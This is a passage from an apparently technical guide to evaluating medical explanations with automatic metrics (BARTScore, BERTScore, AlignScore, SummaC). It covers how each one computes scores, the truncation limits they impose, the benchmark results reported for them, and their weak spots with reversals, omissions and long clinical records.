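*GEP* recommends BERT over RoBERTa because BERT gives lower scores. That alone is a weak reason, since lower scores help separate good answers from bad ones only if the scores of bad answers drop more than those of good answers.

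### How BARTScore turns probability into a score

BART is a language model with two parts: one reads a text and the other writes a new text, token by token. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, do not let it write freely. They feed it one text, x, and calculate how probable each token of a second, existing text, y, would have been as the next token. If y has m tokens, the score is

BARTScore = (1/m) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x)]

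Each term is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, given x and all the tokens of y before it. The logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for smaller probabilities, so scores closer to 0 are better. Yuan and colleagues print the formula as a weighted sum, but *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives it as an average, and the official program, *bart_score.py*, also divides by the number of tokens. Without the division, explanations would score worse simply for being longer.

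BARTScore gives all tokens equal weight. Yuan and colleagues also tried ignoring common function words, weighting tokens by idf, and weighting them by prior probability, but none of these beat equal weighting.

Swapping the texts changes the question that the score answers:

| Direction | BART reads | BART scores | What the score mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to candidate | The source | The candidate | Whether the candidate is a likely continuation of the record |
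| Reference to candidate | The reference | The candidate | Precision: whether the candidate stays close to the expert's content |
| Candidate to reference | The candidate | The reference | Recall: whether the candidate covers the expert's content |

Only the first direction, which Yuan and colleagues call "faithfulness", uses the patient's notes, so only that one directly bears on whether an explanation is faithful to them. Their F score is the arithmetic mean of the other two directions and measures agreement with the reference. In the candidate-to-reference direction, adding a false warning to an explanation that includes all of the expert's points may lower the score very little, because BART never scores the words of the warning.

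### One wrong word against an unusual paraphrase

Take the reversal from the metformin example, "Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen", and count each word as a token. Suppose seven words each have a log-probability of −0.3, a probability of about 74%, while "started" has −6.9, a probability of about 0.1%. These values are invented. The score is

(7 × (−0.3) + (−6.9)) / 8 = −9.0 / 8 = −1.125

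Now suppose that every word of the correct paraphrase, "The drug was discontinued since renal function had worsened", is a little unexpected and has a log-probability of −1.5 (about 22%). The sentence's average is then also −1.5, which is worse than the reversal's score. BART gives the wrong word in the reversal a very low probability, but averaging it with the other words hides the error.

As with ROUGE, length makes this worse. With the same invented values, one wrong word in a 500-token explanation lowers the score only from −0.300 to −0.313. Stock phrases have a similar effect. If the reversal is followed by eight predictable tokens at −0.2 each, such as advice to ask a doctor about any concerns, its score improves from −1.125 to −0.66, even though the medical content is just as wrong.

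An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by saving the individual token values, which the program already calculates, and checking the lowest ones. In this case, "started" would appear at −6.9. Many low values will come from rare drug names and unusual phrasing, so they can show a person where to look but can't settle whether the explanation is faithful.

### Choosing the model, layer and training data

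BERTScore and BARTScore can each be computed with different language models, and the choice of model affects the score. The BERTScore package supports about 130 models. Its default for English is RoBERTa-large, but the developers recommend the newer DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI because its scores agree better with human ratings. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores from a BERT model with extra training on MNLI correlated slightly better with translation ratings for all seven languages tested, by 0.003 to 0.028. This training may help to separate opposites somewhat, but BERTScore still only averages similarities between tokens and doesn't use the model's entailment predictions.

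Models such as RoBERTa process text in successive layers, each of which produces its own embeddings. BERTScore works best with embeddings from the middle and upper-middle layers, and its performance drops with those from the last layers. For RoBERTa-large, the default is layer 17 of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose it because its scores agreed best with human ratings of translated text, so it may not be the best layer for medical explanations.

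A model trained on medical or scientific text may work better than a general one. A general tokenizer may split "hydroxyzine" and "hydralazine" into pieces, some of which match, and a general model has seen few examples of either drug. The *BERTScore* package offers SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, but according to an older release page, SciBERT's default layer was copied from ordinary BERT and not tuned. A specialist model with a badly chosen layer could do worse than a general one, so it should be tested on explanations that experts have already rated. Specialist training also doesn't stop opposites from scoring as similar, because "started" and "stopped" occur in the same places in clinical notes too.

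BARTScore depends just as much on training. Yuan and colleagues tested three main versions:

- BART as first released;
- BART after further training on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with summaries, which is the default in their program;
- the second version after still more training on 30,000 pairs of paraphrases from a collection called ParaBank2.

The *BARTScore* documentation includes an example that scores "This is fun." with "This is interesting." as the input. The news version returns −2.51 and the paraphrase version −2.34, so the choice of version alone can change a score by 0.17. The news version suits comparisons with a source, while the paraphrase version suits comparisons with a reference. The developers also provide scripts for training BARTScore on other pairs of texts, which could include clinical notes and their summaries.

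Yuan and colleagues also tried adding short phrases such as "in summary" before the scored text. The phrases improved agreement with ratings of how much content a summary covered, but often made the scores worse at detecting factual errors, so they are better left out when evaluating faithfulness.

With so many options, a BERTScore of 0.87 means little without its settings. The package prints a code such as `roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)`, which records the model, layer, weighting and software versions, and the developers ask authors to publish it. *MedRECT* (2025), a benchmark for finding and correcting errors in Japanese and English clinical texts, reports its settings well. It used F1 without rescaling from mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual model chosen so that one model could score both languages. It gave every undetected error a similarity of 0, so its averages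 reflect both detection and the quality of the correction.

### Long explanations and silent cuts

Most BERTScore models read at most 512 tokens, including two that mark the start and end of the text, so the package cuts off everything after the first 510. As a rough rule, English needs 1.3 tokens per word, and medical terms often need more, so 510 tokens cover fewer than 400 words.

Expert explanations are often longer than that. With the default model, BERTScore would ignore roughly the last 240 of the 630 words in an average JAMA explanation. Explanations of exam answers often discuss the wrong options near the end, so the comparison may leave out that discussion entirely. Truncation can also lower the score of a sound explanation. If the expert discusses kidney function in the first paragraph and the candidate discusses it in the last, BERTScore may cut the candidate's paragraph before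 comparing the two texts.

BART's limit is 1,024 tokens, or somewhat under 800 words, which is enough for most explanations but not for most hospital records. The official BARTScore program cuts both texts at this length, and its code contains no warning about the cut. If the note about stopping metformin is on page five of the record, the program cuts it off, and BART can assign a low probability to a faithful statement about metformin.

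Other software may have tighter limits. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score*, part of a toolkit for measuring how uncertain language models are, cuts texts off at 256 tokens (about 200 words) by default. It also calculates only the candidate-to-reference direction, although the setting is called "rh", which looks like "reference to hypothesis", with "hypothesis" meaning the candidate. According to Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, the TorchMetrics version of BERTScore trims any text longer than its `max_length` setting.

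To check whether the program cuts off a long explanation without warning, an evaluator can add "Metformin is safe at any level of kidney function" to the end and score it again. If the score does not change at all, the program cut the sentence before scoring. For a whole test set, it is better to count tokens with the model's own tokenizer and report how many texts exceed the limit. The evaluator can then split long texts into matching sections or use a model with a longer limit. The BERTScore developers suggest XLNet, but its best layer and score range differ from RoBERTa's, so results from the two models should not be reported in the same table.

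### Where the scores improve on word overlap

Learned similarity metrics improve on ROUGE most clearly in recognizing rewording. *StethoLM* (2026), a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, was evaluated mainly with BERTScore because phrases such as "basilar crepitations" and "crackles at the lung bases" mean the same thing but share no words, so ROUGE-1 would score the pair 0. The paper still reports clinical accuracy separately, using a model judge, because an answer can correctly describe a sound as abnormal and then name the wrong disease.

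In one experiment on general text, Zhang and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of how well shortened texts kept the meaning of the originals. BERTScore recall correlated with these ratings at 0.64, against 0.53 for METEOR and 0.51 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore precision reached only 0.36, so the choice between precision and recall affected the correlation more than the choice of metric did.

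Context also gives BERTScore some sensitivity to word order. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 667 pairs of questions in which swapped words often changed the meaning, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The area under the ROC curve for telling true paraphrases from false ones was 0.69 for BERTScore and 0.54 for ROUGE-L, which was little better than guessing. A BERT classifier trained on such pairs reached 0.83. BERTScore should therefore be better than ROUGE-1 at distinguishing "Dehydration caused the kidney injury" from "The kidney injury caused dehydration", but it will miss many such errors.

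The best evidence on how well the metrics measure faithfulness to a source comes from Yuan and colleagues, who compared them on three sets of news summaries. The first set has 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary, and each metric's result is the share of pairs in which the correct summary scored higher. For the other two sets, the results are Pearson correlations between metric scores and human ratings of factual accuracy.

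| Metric | Correct against incorrect summary | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| BARTScore, original BART | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| BARTScore, news version | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore, paraphrase version | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The news version of BARTScore came very close to the human result of 0.84 on the first set, but it had the advantage of being trained on CNN/DailyMail. The XSum results are more worrying for medical use, because no metric in the table correlated more than weakly with the accuracy of those summaries. XSum summaries compress a whole article into one sentence, mostly in new words. Medical explanations also reword their source heavily, and they add outside knowledge, so they may resemble XSum summaries more than CNN/DailyMail ones, which stay close to the article.

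BERTScore's gain is less certain. On SummEval, another set of CNN/DailyMail summaries, its Spearman correlation with factual accuracy was 0.11, below all three versions of ROUGE (0.12 to 0.19). The news version of BARTScore reached 0.38.

### Similarity and likelihood are not entailment

"eGFR fell from 48 to 24" entails "eGFR fell", but "eGFR fell" does not entail "eGFR fell from 48 to 24". BERTScore's F1 is the same whichever of the two is the candidate, because swapping candidate and reference only swaps precision and recall. A candidate that invents the numbers when the reference lacks them therefore gets the same F1 as one that omits them when the reference includes them.

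A similarity scale also has no way to represent contradiction. If the notes contain "Metformin was stopped", then "Metformin was started" contradicts them and "The patient enjoys tennis" is merely irrelevant, yet the contradiction is far more similar to the original sentence.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore has difficulty with factual errors. They ranked 560 translated sentences by similarity to a reference. One translation replaced a lack of German with a lack of English. Human raters ranked it 558th, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of the equivalent 5 ft 11 in. The raters ranked it 124th, and BERTScore ranked it 551st. Medical explanations contain many such conversions, for instance between a blood glucose of 126 mg/dL and 7.0 mmol/L.

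Studies of medical text have found the same weakness. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for reports on spine MRI scans, reversing a negation lowered BERTScore by 6.6%, as much as a harmless paraphrase did. Moving a finding to the wrong location lowered it by 5.3%, while superficial changes to the report's structure lowered it by 11.5%. Li and colleagues tested edited medical reports and found that BERTScore F1 was robust to superficial changes but penalized clinically significant errors too little. In *MedMeta* (2026), BERTScore for whole conclusions was nearly the same whether models had worked from true or negated evidence.

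BARTScore does have a direction, but it measures how probable a sentence is given the notes, not whether the notes support it. After notes about metformin and failing kidneys, "lactic acidosis" is fairly predictable because the phrase often appears in writing about them. BART may therefore give a good score both to a sentence that warns of lactic acidosis and to one that states, without support from the notes, that the patient has it. A supported statement can also be hard to predict. A fall in eGFR from 48 to 24 supports "kidney function halved", but predicting "halved" takes some arithmetic, and a blander word such as "declined" would probably score better.

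Yuan and colleagues compared BARTScore's ranking of 24 summarization systems with the human ranking and found it less reliable for systems that only copy sentences from the source. BART assigns high probability to words copied from its input, so these summaries all tend to score well. An explanation that copies "Metformin discontinued" from the notes would have the same advantage over one that tells the patient why the drug was stopped.

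## Checking support in a source text with AlignScore

ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and BARTScore can all give a high score to "Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen", although the patient's notes contradict it. A factual-consistency metric such as AlignScore estimates whether the source supports a statement, so this sentence should score low even if its wording is familiar. Evaluators can also use the metric without an expert-written reference explanation.

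*AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a definition of alignment that is close to entailment. Text b is aligned with text a if a contains all the information in b and does not contradict it. With the metformin notes as text a, "Metformin was stopped" is aligned, but the reversal and the true addition are not.

### Training data and model

To teach a model this relation, Zha and colleagues converted 15 existing datasets from seven tasks into pairs of texts.

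| Task | Datasets | What makes a pair aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | The first text entails the second |
| Fact verification | 2 | The evidence supports the claim |
| Paraphrase | 3 | Both texts have the same meaning |
| Semantic similarity | 2 | No yes-or-no label; people rated the similarity on a scale |
| Question answering | 2 | The passage supports the answer |
| Information retrieval | 1 | The passage answers a search query |
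| Summarization | 1 | The article supports the summary |

To convert question answering data, the researchers used a helper model to merge each question and answer into one statement, such as "The sale of Weather Company assets closed on January 29, 2016". Statements built from wrong answers served as examples of unaligned text. The researchers made more unaligned examples by deleting a quarter of the tokens in a supported text and using a language model to fill the gaps. They used at most 500,000 examples from any one dataset, which gave 4.7 million pairs in total.

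AlignScore uses RoBERTa, in a "base" version with 125 million parameters and a "large" one with 355 million. On top of RoBERTa sit three small output layers, called heads, because the datasets have different kinds of labels:

- a three-way head, which gives probabilities for "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral";
- a binary head, which gives probabilities for "aligned" and "not aligned";
- a regression head, which gives a number for the degree of similarity.

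Training minimizes the sum of the three heads' errors, weighted equally. For scoring, AlignScore uses only the three-way head's probability of "aligned", which worked better than the other two heads' outputs in the developers' tests. The developers also retrained the model, leaving out one training task at a time. Removing question answering lowered performance the most, while removing natural language inference improved results on most benchmarks, perhaps because its sentence pairs are short.

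### How AlignScore calculates the score

The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 tokens.
2. Split the candidate into sentences.
3. For every pair of a chunk and a sentence, calculate the probability that the sentence is aligned with the chunk.
4. For each sentence, keep the highest probability from any chunk.
5. Average these highest values over all the sentences.

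If o is the source with chunks o₁, o₂, … and l is the candidate with sentences l₁, l₂, …, the formula is

AlignScore(o, l) = meanⱼ maxᵢ alignment(oᵢ, lⱼ)

Here is an example with invented probabilities for a record of two chunks:

| Candidate sentence | Admission notes | Discharge notes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR fell to 24. | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Metformin was discontinued. | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
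| The patient has diabetic eye disease. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.98 + 0.05)/3 = 0.67. It can be read roughly as the share of the candidate that the source supports.

Splitting the source keeps each comparison within RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens, which avoids the silent truncation that affects BERTScore and BARTScore. Hospital records are long enough to need this splitting. *WisPerMed at "Discharge Me!"* (Damm, Pakull and colleagues, 2024) reports that the input for a competition on writing parts of discharge summaries averaged about 1,775 words, or 4,243 tokens, per patient, which is about a dozen chunks.

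Zha and colleagues do not mention any overlap between AlignScore's chunks of source text, but *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), on generating biomedical abstracts, describes the chunks as overlapping. Overlap matters when two related facts lie on either side of a boundary between chunks, so an evaluator should check whether the software overlaps them.

### SummaC, an earlier relative

SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2022, also checks candidates sentence by sentence, but it splits the source into single sentences too. A model trained on natural language inference scores every pair of source and candidate sentences. SummaC-ZS keeps the highest score for each candidate sentence and averages these scores. SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer to combine all the scores for each candidate sentence.

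The candidate "Metformin was discontinued after eGFR fell to 24" combines two sentences from the source "eGFR fell from 48 to 24. Metformin discontinued." Neither source sentence alone entails the candidate, so SummaC may give it a low score. AlignScore compares the candidate with both sentences at once, but to score it highly, the model must still infer "after" from the order of the sentences.

An experiment on court judgments shows the same difference. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, retrieved source sentences similar to each summary sentence. They gave the metrics either those sentences alone or each one with the two sentences on each side of it. The wider context raised the average AlignScore from 0.36 to 0.64, but SummaC-ZS only from 0.36 to 0.39. The experiment had no human ratings, so the higher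 scores may not be more accurate.

### Test results in 2023 and since

Laban and colleagues also assembled the SummaC benchmark, six sets of summaries with human judgments. Zha and colleagues used it to compare metrics by the area under the ROC curve, here multiplied by 100. The last column gives the results for one of the six sets, which uses XSum summaries.

| Metric | Average of six sets | One-sentence summaries (XSumFaith) |
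|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 88.6 | 75.8 |
| AlignScore-base | 87.4 | 79.4 |
| SummaC-Conv | 81.0 | 70.3 |
| BARTScore | 80.9 | 62.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| BERTScore | 72.1 | 49.0 |

AlignScore clearly outperformed the other metrics in 2023, but the test texts were general, largely news. It did worst on the XSum summaries, which probably resemble medical explanations more than the other test sets do.

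Newer checkers outperform AlignScore. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small checking model and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim, usually one written by a language model. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing gives a score of 50. The organizers later added an eleventh dataset, which the 2026 averages in the table below exclude. Those averages come from the scores for each dataset in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which describes a system that combines the answers of three models.

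| Checker | Balanced accuracy on the ten original datasets |
|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 78.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 78.7 |

Progress has been uneven. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions written by experts, AlignScore reached 58.3 and the two 2026 systems only about 60. These answers resemble medical explanations more than news summaries do, so the higher averages may overstate how well any of these checkers would work on medical explanations.

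AlignScore scores close to other small checkers in some comparisons. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six datasets and reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. AlignScore-large averaged 80.5, MiniCheck 81.4 and GPT-5 85.9. The paper's own model, InFi-Checker, averaged 83.7. InFi-Checker also quotes the evidence, names the type of error and proposes a correction, which is more useful to a reviewer than a score alone.

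Fewer results are available for medical text. *GraphCheck* (2025), a checker that first extracts a network of facts from the text, beat MiniCheck by 8.1% on three sets of medical and scientific claims. One of these is SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts. A third-party list, Wizwand's *Fact-checking on SCIFact*, reports balanced accuracies of 71.7 for AlignScore, 78.1 for MiniCheck, 83.2 for GPT-4o and 90.3 for OpenAI's o1. These figures are only a rough guide for explanations, which are harder to check than single claims.

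A benchmark average also doesn't show which mistakes a checker makes. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared five leading checkers on LLM-AggreFact and found that those with similar averages often disagreed about individual claims. Two of the models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. LLM-AggreFact also contains few outright contradictions, according to *MiniCheck*, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a checker will catch a reversal such as "started" for "stopped".

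The main argument for using AlignScore today is its low cost. In the *MiniCheck* experiments, checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.20 in computing time with AlignScore and $107 with GPT-4. But MiniCheck-FT5 cost $0.24, so there is little reason to use AlignScore alone in a new evaluation, except to compare the results with those of older studies.

### How an average hides one bad sentence

Suppose an explanation has five sentences, and the notes clearly support four of them. AlignScore gives those four 0.98 each and the fifth 0.02. The average is

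(4 × 0.98 + 0.02) / 5 = 0.788

The fifth sentence might be "Metformin was started", which could harm the patient. It might also be "Metformin can contribute to lactic acidosis when the kidneys fail", which is true and useful but absent from the notes. The explanation gets 0.788 in both cases.

| Explanation | Mean | Minimum | Sentences below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five supported sentences | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
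| Four supported, one reversal | 0.788 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Four supported, one true addition | 0.788 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Nineteen supported, one reversal | 0.932 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Five sentences at 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Zha and colleagues chose the mean so that a single inconsistent sentence would not dominate the score. That makes sense for comparing summarization systems, but in medicine one sentence can decide what a patient does. The fourth row has about as many sentences as a typical 410-word explanation, and a reversal there lowers the score by less than 0.05. The mean even ranks the fourth row above the last, where the model classifies every sentence with some uncertainty but rejects none.

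Reporting the minimum sentence score exposes the reversal however long the explanation is, but a single false alarm can then give a faithful explanation a low score. If a checker accepts 89% of supported sentences, as the two models in GauntletScore do, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful explanation of 20 sentences has a 90% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.89²⁰). Rejecting every explanation with a low minimum would therefore reject most long, faithful ones.

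Keeping all the sentence scores is more useful because an evaluator can then report how many sentences fall below a cut-off and show a reviewer each of those sentences beside the source chunk that best matches it. The evaluator should set the cut-off using sentences that clinicians have already checked. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* also recommends trying a separate cut-off for each kind of data, although the gains in the *MiniCheck* tests were small.

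Neither the minimum nor the sentence scores can separate the reversal from the true addition, because both statements have a low probability of "aligned". AlignScore's three-way head also calculates probabilities for "contradict" and "neutral", which could separate them, but AlignScore discards these. For the reversal, the head might give 0.02 for "aligned", 0.95 for "contradict" and 0.03 for "neutral", and for the true addition 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Once a trial on clinical text has shown that the labels are reliable, an evaluator could save these probabilities and use them to send likely contradictions to a clinician first. MiniCheck cannot be used this way, because its training merged "contradict" and "neutral" into one label, "unsupported". Even a correct "neutral" label doesn't show whether the addition is true, so an evaluator would still need to check it against medical literature.

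The score also depends on punctuation. "Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen, which raises the risk of lactic acidosis" is one sentence with one unsupported part, so it might score 0.02. Written as two sentences, the same content might score 0.98 and 0.02, an average of 0.50. Splitting every sentence into single facts would remove this effect. In the *MiniCheck* tests, this splitting raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 70.4 to 71.5 but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's from 74.7 to 73.3, and it required two to four times as much computation.

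### Records that change over time

AlignScore compares each sentence with one chunk of the source at a time and never combines chunks. If the January notes give an eGFR of 48 and the March notes, several pages later, give 24, no single chunk supports "eGFR halved between January and March". The model might give 0.15 for one chunk and 0.20 for the other, so the correct sentence would score only 0.20, the higher of the two. Mujahid and colleagues found a related problem in court judgments and stories, where AlignScore scores fell sharply for general statements that overlapped with many parts of the source.

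Taking the maximum can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a note from the second day in hospital reads "Continue metformin", and the discharge note reads "Metformin discontinued". The candidate "Metformin was continued" could get 0.97 from the earlier note. AlignScore uses that value, so the discharge note doesn't lower the score even though it supersedes the earlier one. Later notes in hospital records often reverse earlier plans, so the evaluator should restrict the source to the relevant dates or check the current medication list separately.

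### Clinical language, numbers and rewording

The 15 datasets used to train AlignScore draw on material such as Wikipedia articles, web searches and how-to guides, and ten of them have source texts averaging fewer than 55 words. None of the datasets consists of clinical notes, so AlignScore may misread shorthand such as "d/c", which can mean "discontinued" or "discharged". Full stops in abbreviations can also cause the program that divides text into sentences to split it in the wrong places. AlignScore covers only English, although *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) applies the same procedure to Russian.

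Checking numbers and dates often requires calculation. The notes support "eGFR fell by half" and "eGFR is now below 30", but the model has to work out both from 48 and 24. It must also distinguish "500 mg" from "5000 mg" even when the surrounding text matches. Hobbs and Hinson added a separate rule to their system to compare the numbers in a claim with those in the source. That rule and one other decided only 189 of 29,320 claims, but doses and laboratory values are much more common in medical explanations than in the benchmark's mostly general texts. An exact comparison of numbers and units takes little compute, and a reviewer can dismiss the false alarms from rounding and unit conversion.

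Links between events are difficult even for much larger models. Bai and colleagues created errors in general texts by swapping cause and effect, or earlier and later events. GPT-5 correctly named this type of error in only 17% of cases, compared with 89% for the better version of InFi-Checker, which had been trained on such errors. In some of the other cases, GPT-5 may have detected the error but misclassified it. AlignScore doesn't name error types, so if it gave "Dehydration followed the kidney injury" a low score, the reviewer would still have to find the problem.

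Harmless rewording can also lower the score. When Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase or condense summaries of court judgments, AlignScore often dropped sharply. Scores were steadier for science fiction and computer science texts. The study did not test medical texts, and no humans checked the rewritten summaries, so some may contain real errors. But a plain-language explanation rewords technical notes, so the same problem could lower the scores of the explanations that patients understand best.

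### Omissions

AlignScore cannot penalize missing information, because it only scores sentences that the candidate contains. Deleting the sentence about lactic acidosis from the five-sentence example raises the score from 0.788 to 0.98, although the patient loses a useful warning. "Metformin was stopped" alone would score close to 1. In one of their test sets, Zha and colleagues also did not count a summary as factually inconsistent if its only fault was leaving out a key point.

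Coverage therefore needs its own measure. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026), on summaries written for patients, uses

omission rate = important fields missing from the summary / important fields filled in the record

If the record has values for eGFR, creatinine and metformin, and the summary leaves out creatinine, the omission rate is 1/3. *FactsR* (2025) reports the completeness of a generated clinical note as the share of a comparison note that it covers. An evaluator can do something similar with AlignScore by using the explanation as the source and a list of required facts as the candidate. A low score for any fact means the explanation may have left it out.

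### Using a reference in place of the source

AlignScore accepts any two texts, so researchers can also use it to estimate whether an expert's reference supports the candidate. Li and colleagues did this in their tests of radiology metrics, comparing rewritten reports with the radiologists' original reports. In the discharge summary competition, the official scores compared generated sections with the sections that clinicians had written. Damm and colleagues also calculated a separate score, likewise called AlignScore, against the rest of the discharge summary to help choose between candidates before any reference was available.

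The metformin example shows how the results can differ:

| Candidate sentence | Does the source support it? | Does the reference support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function had fallen. | Yes | Yes |
| eGFR fell from 48 to 24. | Yes | No, it gives no numbers |
| Metformin was stopped because kidney function had fallen. | Only if the checker accepts the implied cause | Yes |
| Metformin was started because kidney function had fallen. | No | No |

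For exam explanations, an expert's reference explanation can be a better source text than the case description because it may include textbook knowledge that the description lacks. But a low score may then only mean that the expert chose different details, so the score measures agreement with one expert rather than faithfulness to the patient's record.

Mistakes in any source text the evaluator chooses will affect the score. If someone typed an eGFR of 84 instead of 24 into the notes, an explanation that gives the true value will score badly.

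## Checking statements missing from the reference or the source

A low AlignScore may mean that a sentence contradicts the patient's notes, or only that the notes don't cover its content. A low ROUGE score is also ambiguous, because the expert who wrote the reference may have left out facts that are in the notes. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing every statement with both the notes and the reference.

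### Sorting statements by two questions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the candidate into statements that each make one claim. Keep conditions such as "if eGFR falls below 30" attached to the claim they limit.
2. Decide for each statement whether the source supports it.
3. Decide whether the reference contains it.
4. Split the reference in the same way, and compare each of its statements with the source and the candidate. This step finds omissions.

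The table applies the first three steps to four statements from a possible explanation of the metformin decision.

| Does the source support it? | Does the reference contain it? | Statement | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Metformin was stopped. | The accuracy of the record, by spot checks |
| Yes | No | eGFR fell from 48 to 24. | Whether the reader needs it |
| No | Yes | The fall in kidney function was the reason for stopping metformin. | Whether the inference holds for this patient |
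| No | No | Metformin can contribute to lactic acidosis when the kidneys fail. | The notes for a contradiction, then medical knowledge |

The eGFR values are correct, but they lower the explanation's ROUGE precision. The only open question is whether they are relevant to the reader, since a clinician may want them but a patient may find them confusing.

The expert inferred the stated reason for stopping metformin, and the inference is probably right. But doctors also pause metformin before some scans that use contrast dye, so a clinician should confirm the reason before anyone relies on it.

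Statements found in neither the reference nor the source take the most work to check, because they include both harmless and dangerous ones. "Metformin was started" is one of these, and comparing it with the notes shows that it contradicts them. "The patient has diabetic eye disease" doesn't contradict the notes, but no textbook can confirm it, so the evaluator has to consult the patient's wider record or the treating doctor. Anyone can look up the statement about lactic acidosis, because it is general medicine.

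*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) makes a similar division when it instructs a model to split answers into claims. The model labels claims about the individual patient as context, and only claims about diagnosis and management are then checked against medical sources. The model also rewrites advice in general form. For example, an instruction to keep an 80-year-old from eating until stroke risk is cleared becomes a claim about patients with a suspected transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode.

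### Facts that doctors add to hospital notes

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) shows how often the two questions have different answers. Its method, FairSumEval, sorts the facts in discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay and set out what should happen next. Two language models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medically specialized Med42-v2-70B, wrote summaries from the earlier notes for 200 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database of critical-care records. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, split these summaries and the doctors' own into single facts and answered both questions for each fact. It had to quote the exact supporting passage for every "yes".

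The doctors' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the earlier notes supported only 6,301 of them (18.8%). The notes supported 65.4% of the facts from Llama and 63.5% of those from Med42. The published counts give these shares for the four outcomes:

| Facts in the generated summaries | Llama-3.3-70B | Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes support it, doctor's summary contains it | 31% | 23% |
| Notes support it, doctor's summary lacks it | 34% | 41% |
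| Notes don't support it, doctor's summary contains it | 9% | 5% |
| Notes don't support it, doctor's summary lacks it | 26% | 31% |

A comparison with the doctor's summary alone would penalize the model equally for the second and fourth rows, even though the facts in the second row are in the notes.

Omissions are equally easy to misread. Llama's summaries covered 2,607 of the doctors' 33,522 facts, a recall of 8%. But only 6,301 of the doctors' facts were supported, so even a model that reproduced every supported fact would reach 19%. When only supported facts count, Llama's recall is 33%.

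Many of the other facts were probably not available to the model. A doctor may decide on the day of discharge that the patient should see a kidney specialist in two weeks, or may learn something in conversation that nobody wrote down. A model that works from earlier notes can include the appointment only by guessing, and a correct guess would raise its ROUGE score. Leaving out a fact that the notes support is better evidence of a failure, although a doctor and a model can reasonably choose different details from a long record.

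Dua and colleagues measure agreement separately for supported and unsupported facts. If the doctor's summary has R facts of one kind, the generated summary has G, and M of them match, then

overlap = M / (R + G − M)

M averages two counts because one text may use three facts to state what the other states in one. Among supported facts, 2,091 of the doctors' facts appear in Llama's summaries and 3,240 of Llama's facts appear in the doctors' summaries, so M is 2,665.5. The overlap is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5) = 0.26. For unsupported facts, the average overlap per admission is 0.03.

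ROUGE-L mostly tracked overlap in unsupported facts, the less useful of these two measures. Across the admissions, its Spearman correlation with Llama's overlap was 0.49 for unsupported facts and 0.10 for supported ones, while for Med42 the figures were 0.42 and 0.21. This is plausible because unsupported facts make up four-fifths of the doctors' text and so supply most of the words that ROUGE-L can match. A high ROUGE-L score on one of these summaries is therefore weak evidence that the model made good use of the notes. SummaC-ZS correlated only weakly with either measure, since a summary can agree with the notes throughout and still include different facts than the doctor chose.

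The figure of 18.8% may be too low, because the models received written notes but no tables of laboratory results or medication orders. Some "unsupported" facts were probably elsewhere in the record. For 86 admissions the notes were too long to fit, so the models saw only the earliest ones. This did not cause the low figure, because the share was even lower (14.3%) in the 114 admissions where all the notes fitted.

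Errors by the sorting model matter more. Five clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 of its decisions about support, but in a larger check Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with 14% of its "no support" labels. If Claude was right every time, the true share would be about 28%, still less than half the share for the generated summaries.

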